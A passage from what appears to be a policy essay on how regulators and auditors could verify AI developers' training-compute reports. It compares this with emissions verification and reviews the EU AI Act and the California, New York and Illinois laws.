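Other differences come from unclear rules. To save memory, chips often discard intermediate results during training and compute them again later. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a run that a developer declares as 10^25 FLOP although the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. In the example above, the formula gives 9 × 10^25 FLOP, but with the same proportion of repeated work the chips would perform 1.35 × 10^26. Two honest developers could report identical runs on opposite sides of 10^26 FLOP, a threshold in some AI laws. The agency has to say which operations count before it can treat a mismatch as an error.

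It also has to ask separately about the training that follows pretraining. A developer that applies the formula only to its pretraining tokens can leave out the reasoning stage entirely, and the rest of the report will still look fine. The same happens in emissions reporting when an operator forgets a boiler.

### A false report that adds up

Suppose the developer really trained the model on 4 × 10^13 tokens. The true figure is then 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, and the run took 69 days and used 116.7 GWh. The developer can hide this in at least two ways.

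| | True run | First false report | Second false report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 4 × 10^13 | 3 × 10^13 | 3 × 10^13 |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 1.2 × 10^26 | 9 × 10^25 | 9 × 10^25 |
| Utilization | 40% | 40% | 30% |
| Duration | 69 days | 52 days | 69 days |
| Electricity | 116.7 GWh | 87.5 GWh | 116.7 GWh |

In the first false report, the developer lowers the token count and recalculates every other figure to match. The report is internally consistent, as the gas-fired plant's false report was, so only someone with outside records of chip time or electricity use could notice the missing 17 days and 29 GWh.

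The second false report is harder to expose. The developer gives the true duration and electricity use but claims that the chips ran less efficiently than they did. The claimed utilization of 30 percent is at the low end of the normal range, and the report also agrees with the cloud bill and the power meter. To expose the lie, someone has to establish how many tokens the model processed, and the developer's own training logs are the obvious place to look.

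Even the first false report may pass a comparison with outside records, because developers also use the same chips to run finished models for users, which is called inference, and to test new ideas in smaller training runs. Transformer cites one estimate that inference took 44 percent of OpenAI's compute. If the agency finds 17 more days of activity than the report shows, the developer can say that it used the chips for inference or experiments.

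The gap is also a smaller percentage when the agency looks at the whole company's electricity use. The missing 29 GWh is about 5 percent of annual use for a developer that owns only these 50,000 chips and runs them all year, and about 0.5 percent for one with 500,000 similar chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that a small share of all AI compute could fall within the margin of error of checks such as power sensors.

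One remedy is to make the developer account for all its chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls this compute accounting. The developer declares every use, and the agency adds them up to see whether enough capacity is left over for an undeclared run. In a year, 50,000 chips provide 18.25 million chip-days. The first false report omits about 870,000 of them, so the developer has to declare them somewhere else. It can add them to its experiments, and the total will be correct again. Compute accounting therefore works only if the agency can verify the other uses too, for example by having someone repeat part of the declared work.

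### Cloud bills and chip purchases

Many developers rent chips from cloud companies, which typically bill by the number of chips and the hours of use, so a cloud bill is almost ideal for checking the first false report. The bill for the true run would show about 83 million chip-hours, compared with 62.5 million in the report. At an illustrative price of $2 an hour, the difference would be about $42 million. As with the gas plant, the supplier's bills and the buyer's tax records should both show the full amount.

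*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) proposes enforcing US export controls by auditing how much computing capacity cloud companies provide to each customer. Nobody uses these audits for that purpose yet, and the paper rates their likely effectiveness as medium. They would work well for a dozen known developers, because the agency could require the developers' cloud companies to send it yearly totals.

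The totals would not show what the developer did with the chips, and they would be incomplete if it rented from a company that the agency didn't know about. There are no such totals for chips that a developer owns, because no outside firm sends a bill when, for example, Google trains a model on its own chips in its own data centers. A bill from a cloud company that owns part of the developer is weaker evidence, like a gas bill from a supplier that shares an owner with the plant.

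For developers that own their chips, the agency could look at purchases. Outsiders already track the market. For example, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026. The agency could get exact numbers for each buyer from the manufacturers.

Purchases show how much a developer could have computed, which is usually far more than it used to train one model. At 40 percent utilization, 50,000 chips can perform about 6.3 × 10^26 operations in a year. The false figure is 14 percent of that and the true one 19 percent, so both are possible. A comparison with purchases would expose a developer that claimed to own 20,000 chips when it had bought 50,000. It can't catch a company that reports a false figure within its capacity, and neither could the capacity check missing from EPA's renewable fuel database.

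Purchase records can also be false. Avellar and Grunewald rate tracing chips through shipping papers as low in effectiveness, because smugglers can forge documents and hide behind shell companies. They describe a 2026 indictment in which US prosecutors accused three men linked to the server maker Super Micro of showing inspectors dummy servers with copied serial-number stickers to hide that the real ones had gone to China. A developer that understated its compute would instead want to hide chips it still had. It would also have to deceive the manufacturer or buy through someone else to make its records match the manufacturer's.

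### What a power meter can show

Electricity use is harder to hide than a purchase, because a large training run draws tens of megawatts for weeks and the electricity supplier keeps its own records. A monthly total shows little about how a developer used the power, but more frequent readings can show what kind of work the developer was running.

During training, thousands of chips calculate at the same time and then pause to exchange results, about once a second. Power use rises and falls with this cycle. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method for finding this cycle in readings from a meter for the whole facility. When the operator did not try to hide the training, the method detected at least 96 percent of simulated training runs from five minutes of data, with false alarms in 1 percent of cases. The meter has to take at least two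 readings a second.

These were simulations, and the researchers have not yet tested the method on a real data center. There is some evidence from real hardware at a much smaller scale. Gargiulo (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, recorded the power use of a single Nvidia chip 930 times, for five seconds each, and could separate training from inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy. That required a probe next to the chip taking ten million readings a second, which would be impractical for 50,000 chips.

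A facility meter could help with the first false report even without measuring FLOP. If it detected training for 69 days and the developer had reported 52, the agency would have good reason to ask questions. But the developer could reply that the last 17 days belonged to a different, smaller model. Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't tell how large a run is. Measuring a run's size would require the total energy, which puts only a loose limit on the possible amount of computation if the operator is trying to deceive.

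The main difficulty is converting electricity use into a number of operations. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) allows for a 5 percent error in the chips' own energy counters. For the true run, that would be about 6 GWh, much less than the missing 29 GWh. The conversion can introduce a far larger error. In *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models*, Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) found that even demanding training work on servers with eight H100 chips used on average no more than 76 percent of the rated power. Estimates based on the rating were wrong by 27 to 37 percent.

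The 87.5 GWh in the example is calculated from the servers' rated power. If the servers drew only 76 percent of that power, the true 69-day run would use about 89 GWh. An agency that expected 87.5 GWh from the false report would see about 89 GWh on the meter and conclude that the report was accurate.

Measurements on the developer's own type of server would help a lot. Newkirk and colleagues used measured data to build a model that predicted power use from the number of operations, with an average error of 11.4 percent. That might be accurate enough to detect that a third of the electricity was missing from a report, as long as the chips did nothing else during the run.

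The agency may also find training harder to recognize in future. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that training and inference are becoming more alike. Training a model to reason already includes a lot of inference, because the model has to produce many answers before the developer's software can reward the good ones.

### Estimates by outside researchers

An agency could also compare each report with an independent estimate of the model's training compute. Researchers have produced such estimates for years, mostly to study trends, where a large error in any one estimate matters little.

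Epoch AI sorts its estimates into three classes and gives each a range that it expects to contain the true value 90 percent of the time. The range is a factor of 3 in either direction for "confident" estimates, 10 for "likely" and 31 for "speculative". If a confident estimate for the model in the example were the false 9 × 10^25 FLOP, its range would run from 3 × 10^25 to 2.7 × 10^26, which includes the true figure of 1.2 × 10^26. A check against a speculative estimate could miss a unit error of a factor of ten.

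The best estimates also depend on information from the developer. Epoch AI prefers to calculate the number of operations from a model's published size and training data. If the developer publishes a false token count, researchers who use it will get the same false total as the developer.

*Hugging Carbon* (2026) estimates the carbon emissions from training more than 5,000 models, using compute as one of the inputs. Its expected error is 5 to 15 percent where the main data are direct or reliable, 40 to 70 percent where the compute is known but the hardware is a guess, and 90 to 150 percent where both are guesses. The false report hides 25 percent of the true compute, and only the first group of estimates would be precise enough to reveal that. For a secretive developer, the data needed for such an estimate would have to come from the developer itself.

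Researchers can estimate a model's training compute from its test scores without relying on the developer. They plot the scores of models with known training compute, then use the plot to estimate how much a new model probably needed to reach its score. This assumes that the new model turns compute into ability about as efficiently as the others. The assumption can fail badly, as when GPT-5 scored higher than GPT-4.5 with less pretraining. Later stages of training can also greatly improve a model. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly identical pretraining results but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's combined index of tests.

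Kaplan (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that public estimates of the compute used to train Claude have typically been too high. Most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that were among the most capable in the world. 机器之心 quotes Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, as saying that many took far less. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms.

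Anthropic had corrected outsiders before. A writer reports in a note published by the programmer Simon Willison (2025) that the company got in touch to say Claude 3.7 Sonnet would not count as a 10^26 FLOP model.

Anthropic made these statements about its own figures, and outsiders cannot easily check them. The company could benefit from appearing to need less compute than its rivals. But it has also asked for a lower legal threshold, 10^25 FLOP, which would make it harder for developers to escape regulation by staying below 10^26. Its account is also plausible, because an outsider who sees a very capable model and assumes it was trained with last year's efficiency will overestimate the compute.

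If the estimates are usually too high, they are a poor test for underreporting. Suppose researchers estimate 2 × 10^26 FLOP for a model and the developer reports 9 × 10^25. The developer could be honest and have an efficient method, or it could have hidden a quarter of its compute. The agency could correct for the bias if it knew how large it was. But to measure the bias, it would need to compare the estimates with reports it knew were accurate, and it can't use the estimates to identify those reports.

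## Who would examine an AI developer's records

Outside estimates are too rough to check a developer's compute figure, so someone has to examine the developer's own training records. The EU has an office with the legal power to demand them. The US states that regulate the most advanced models don't yet ask for a compute figure.

### What the laws require now

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose AI model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer calculates the total itself and must notify the European Commission "without delay" if the total reaches the threshold, according to Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*. The act allows two weeks at most. Unless the developer successfully argues that its model is an exception, it must assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm. A total just below the threshold would therefore save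 the developer a good deal of work.

The European Commission (2025) issued guidelines with an annex on training compute. Developers can track chip use or estimate the number of operations from the model's design, and the result should be accurate to within 30 percent of the reported figure, according to PPC Land. Sorbonne University's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* points out that the guidelines are not legally binding. They still show how the Commission interprets the law.

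A 30 percent margin is wide enough that a developer could report 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP for a model that took 1.2 × 10^25. The estimate would still meet the accuracy requirement, even though the true figure is over the threshold.

The act also requires developers to document each model's training compute, training time and energy use, and to hand over the documents if the Commission's AI Office asks. With those figures and the number of chips, the office could run the arithmetic checks described in the previous section.

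The AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026. It can request documents, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). It sent its first formal requests later that month. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, one set covered safety, security and outside evaluations, and another, sent to more than 30 companies, covered copyright and training data. Neither set focused on training compute, though the office may have asked about it.

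California's SB 53 covers developers that have used more than 10^26 operations to train a model. The publicly archived text, AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires those with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework and send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. All covered developers must report serious safety incidents within 15 days. None has to report how much compute it used, so each company works out for itself whether the law applies.

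California's legislature noticed this problem and required the Department of Technology to recommend, by January 1, 2027, whether to update the definitions, with a preference for ones that are "verifiable by parties other than the frontier developer".

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on the same day and uses the same two thresholds. Large developers must file a statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services. Under the amended text, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the statement gives the company's names, addresses, major owners and contacts, but no information about compute. The office may consider additional reporting requirements, so it could probably ask for a compute figure without a new law. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* advises developers to write a memorandum recording their computing assumptions. The act does not require this memorandum, though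 an examiner would want to see it first.

Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, the only state law that requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). New York's amended text does not require an audit when a developer first qualifies, although WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reports that the state requires a single audit at that point.

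President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required companies to report training runs above 10^26 operations to the Commerce Department. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

| Law | Threshold | What the developer tells the government about compute | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | That a model has reached the threshold, and the figure itself on request | The AI Office |
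| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Nothing | Nobody routinely, though the attorney general can sue |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Nothing, unless the new office adds a requirement | The new office, if it does |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | Nothing | From 2028, an auditor the developer hires |

The Illinois audit can't expose a company that falsely claims to be below the threshold, because only a company that accepts that it is a large frontier developer will hire an auditor. The audit could still find a second model that a covered developer had wrongly left out.

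The penalties differ even more than the duties. New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation. If a developer hiding its compute had a 20 percent chance of getting caught, the expected penalty would be at most $200,000, and complying with the law could easily cost more. The EU can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million, so the expected penalty at the same chance of detection would be at most €120 million.

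### What an examiner would look for

In the last section, a developer trained a model on 4 × 10^13 tokens, reported 3 × 10^13, and hid the gap by understating how efficiently its chips ran. The cloud bill and the power meter readings were both consistent with the report.

The training logs would not match the report. A model learns in steps, and the log records each one. If each step processed 10 million tokens, the true run had 4 million steps, while the report implies 3 million. Developers also save copies of the model, called checkpoints, so that they can restart after a fault. If this developer saved one every 10,000 steps, it has 400 checkpoints, but the report implies only 300. To hide the difference, it would have to rewrite the log and delete or relabel the extra checkpoints.

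An examiner who suspected forged logs could choose a checkpoint and ask the developer to repeat the next 100 steps. The true run took 69 days, or about 1.5 seconds per step, while the false report implies 2 seconds. All 50,000 chips could repeat the steps in two and a half minutes, and even if setup took an hour, the chip time would cost about $100,000 at $2 per chip-hour. The developer could deliberately slow the chips, so the examiner would have to know the software well enough to notice.

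Employees are another source of evidence, because a training run needs many engineers. The EU has opened a confidential whistleblower tool, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. California protects certain employees who report a violation of SB 53, according to the legislative summaries in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025). If a developer lies about its token count, and 20 people who know the true count each have an independent 2 percent chance of reporting the lie in a given year, the chance that at least one will report it that year is 33 percent.

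### Government examiners

EPA has one employee for about every 680 emissions reporters. With a dozen AI developers, four examiners could handle three companies each. They could learn how each company keeps its logs and return whenever it trained a large model. Together they would see every developer's records, so they could notice if one company counted operations differently from the rest. EPA claimed this as the main advantage of central review in 2009. The examiners also would not depend on the companies for their next contract.

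The European Commission has begun to build some of this capacity. According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), the Commission is setting up secure test environments so that it doesn't have to rely only on what developers tell it. It can also draw on a lead scientific adviser and a panel of 60 independent experts. In New York, a new research center at Binghamton University will evaluate advanced AI systems and help the state review safety frameworks. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that the center has $55 million in backing from donations and capital.

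These bodies are preparing mainly to test finished models rather than examine developers' records. Testing a model's behavior does not show how many tokens the developer trained it on, so the new facilities would help verify compute figures only if the staff could also read the training logs.

Few people can interpret the logs of a 50,000-chip run, and AI developers pay them very well. If each examiner cost the agency $500,000 a year, including overhead, four would cost $2 million, or about $167,000 per developer. That is 0.03 percent of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold. New York's law already provides for such funding by charging large developers for the cost of running the program. Civil service pay rules may be a bigger obstacle than the total cost. Examiners who hope to work for a developer may also be reluctant to offend it.

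The agency also needs a secure way to read the records. If it copied training logs to its own computers, thieves could steal them from the agency as well as from the developer. It could use software that tests the data without keeping them, as EPA does with its Inputs Verification Tool, but that software can't be used to confirm that the data are true. Examiners would learn more by reading the original logs at the developer's offices, and they would not have to take any records away.

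Other work could also take engineers away from compute checks. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents in November. An agency with a few good engineers might reasonably assign them to such incidents first.

### Auditors the developer hires

A private firm can match the salaries developers pay and doesn't have to wait for a government budget. It can also develop methods with several clients and reuse them. Illinois legislators found these arguments persuasive and passed SB 315 by 110 votes to 0 in the House and 52 to 5 in the Senate, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

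OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill. CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* quotes an Anthropic lobbyist praising its "enforceable accountability". Later amendments clarified who could audit and how auditors must protect company secrets, partly in response to Anthropic's concerns. The companies' support shows that they are willing to accept audits by firms they choose, but not that the audits will be strict.

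*Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, makes a more detailed case for private audits. It argues that publishing more information can't be enough, because much of what matters about safety is legitimately confidential and takes expertise to interpret. It calls for independent auditors to have deep access to companies' internal information and defines four levels of assurance. The lowest is an audit of limited duration, and the highest is continuous verification designed to withstand deception. A check of training logs that could detect a consistent false report would need something close to the highest level.

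TechNet, a technology industry group, objected to the Illinois audits, and its representative said they would make private firms reach "highly subjective determinations" about safety without national standards or certification. The objection is serious when an auditor has to judge whether a company has done enough to prevent a catastrophe, but much weaker for training compute, because counting operations takes little judgment once a government has specified which ones to include.

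Cooley, a law firm that advises technology companies, warns of a different risk, that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators." It suggests that developers review the role of legal privilege, which can keep some communications with lawyers confidential. This is sensible advice for a client, but a developer worried about how regulators will use an audit also has a reason to limit what the auditor sees.

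Audit firms would also have very few clients. In July 2025, a California committee proposed adding annual audits to SB 53 but delaying them until 2030 to give the "nascent industry of AI auditors" time to grow (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53*, 2025). The legislature later dropped the audit requirement. Illinois has allowed the industry about 18 months. Daniel Didech, the Illinois bill's House sponsor, said that small specialist firms and the large international accounting firms could already do the work.

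Suppose 12 developers each pay $500,000 a year for audits, and three specialist firms share the market equally. Each firm would have four clients and earn $2 million, so losing one client would cost it a quarter of its audit income. An emissions verifier with 50 similar plants as clients would lose 2 percent. The specialist AI auditor would therefore have a much stronger reason to avoid a dispute with a client, and the threat of losing its license might not outweigh that reason.

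Losing a $500,000 fee would matter little to a large accounting firm. But the firm may also sell the same developer tax advice or consulting worth far more, or use the developer's models in its own business. Illinois bars auditors with specified conflicts of interest, which protects auditors' independence but reduces the number who are eligible.

Rotation makes the shortage worse. If a developer must change auditors every few years, it needs at least two firms without a conflict. Suppose there are three qualified firms, and each has an independent 50 percent chance of a conflict with a given developer. The chance that at least two are eligible to audit that developer is 50 percent. About six of the 12 developers could not rotate, and one or two of those six would have no eligible auditor.

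Illinois also lets the developer send the audit report to the state. An earlier version of California's bill would have required the auditor to send a summary directly to the attorney general. That design seems better for catching false reports, since the developer would have less chance to press the auditor for softer wording before the government saw the results.

### Auditors the regulator assigns

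A regulator could instead choose the auditor and pay it from a charge on developers, much as in the Gujarat experiment. The auditor would have no reason to please the company it examines. The EU already has part of the legal basis for this, because the AI Act lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate models on its behalf. A state could raise the money with a charge on developers like New York's, although New York's law doesn't provide for assigned auditors.

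Assigning auditors to developers doesn't increase the number of auditors, though. With three firms and many conflicts of interest, some developers would have only one possible auditor, so choosing at random would make no difference for them. The firms would also come to depend on a single customer, the regulator. That is safer than depending on the developer, as long as the regulator wants to hear about problems.

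Back-checks are less efficient with so few companies. Suppose three firms audit four developers each, and a government agency repeats three of the 12 audits, chosen at random. If one firm falsified all four of its reports, the agency would miss all of them about 25 percent of the time. If the firm falsified only one, the agency would miss it 75 percent of the time. The agency could repeat all 12 audits, but if it had enough skilled staff for that, it could have done the audits itself.

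A related proposal, California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, would have the state approve private organizations to certify AI developers and let developers choose among them. Certified developers would get some protection in lawsuits over harm. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes the idea, calls such bodies independent verification organizations. The legal protection would give developers a reason to volunteer, which might produce a market for certification sooner than a mandate would. It would also reward developers for finding the most lenient certifier. EPA's fuel credit program offered a similar legal defense to buyers of audited credits, and one of its auditors, Genscape, approved false credits.

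Governments and companies have so far agreed internationally on very little of this. In November 2026, six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Google and Meta did not sign. According to The Next Web, the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" but set no deadlines. It also reported a safety group's complaint that the document lacks enforcement. A signatory could keep this promise by choosing and paying its own auditor, or by deciding that testing was not appropriate.

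### Where the emissions comparison is weak

Conflicts of interest work the same way in emissions reporting and AI development, because they depend on who pays the examiner. Other parts of the comparison are weaker.

AI developers have more to hide from competitors than power plant operators do. Anyone can work out a gas-fired plant's fuel use from its emissions, but a developer's parameter count, token count and utilization would show a rival how efficiently it trains its models. By Kaplan's account, better algorithms explain most of the recent growth in what models can do, so these figures may be among the most valuable the company has. New York and California exempt incident reports and internal risk summaries from public records requests, but neither state's exemption mentions compute reports. A regulator that started collecting them would probably have to rely on general protections for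 trade secrets, and developers would have good reason to resist until it had settled how the reports would be protected.

There is also no agreed way to measure training compute. An emissions verifier works from an approved monitoring plan, legally controlled meters and published emission factors, and an error of 5 percent can stop it from approving a report. The EU's compute guidelines allow an error of 30 percent. The state laws count the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, but they don't specify whether to count operations that chips repeat to save memory. Even a one-third increase from these repeats would put a run of 9 × 10^25 operations above the 10^26 threshold. Two auditors could therefore disagree about whether the law applied without either making a mistake.

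Emissions programs can also tolerate slow verification. EPA expected verifiers to take three to six months, which does little harm when a plant runs the same boiler for decades. An AI developer may replace a model in that time. An annual audit could still lead to a penalty for a false report, but it would often come too late to affect how the developer released the model.

Errors also have different consequences. If one of 8,000 plants hides a tenth of its emissions, the national total barely changes, so checking a small random sample closely makes sense. But an AI law may have failed at its main task if one of a dozen developers hides a model, and a random 5 percent sample would reach one developer only about every 20 months, which is far too rarely. Precision matters less than it does in a carbon market, where every tonne costs money. For a model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, an error of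 30 percent would change nothing under any of these laws. The errors that matter are close to a threshold, and the most important ones may be at companies that have reported nothing to the government.

The same amount of training compute can produce models with very different abilities, whereas a tonne of CO2 does the same harm wherever it comes from. Kaplan says that most of Anthropic's 2026 models, including some of the most capable in the world, stayed below 10^26 FLOP. If that is right, an examiner could confirm the compute figure for each of these models, and none would meet the state laws' definition of a frontier model.
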